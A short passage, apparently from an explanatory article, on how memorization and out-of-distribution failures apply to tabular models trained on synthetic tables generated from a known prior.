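The last two rows are less of a problem for tabular models. Their developers know the prior and can keep generating new tables, so the network has no small, fixed set of tasks to memorize. The failures on unfamiliar inputs matter more for these models, because a real table may not resemble any of the synthetic training data.
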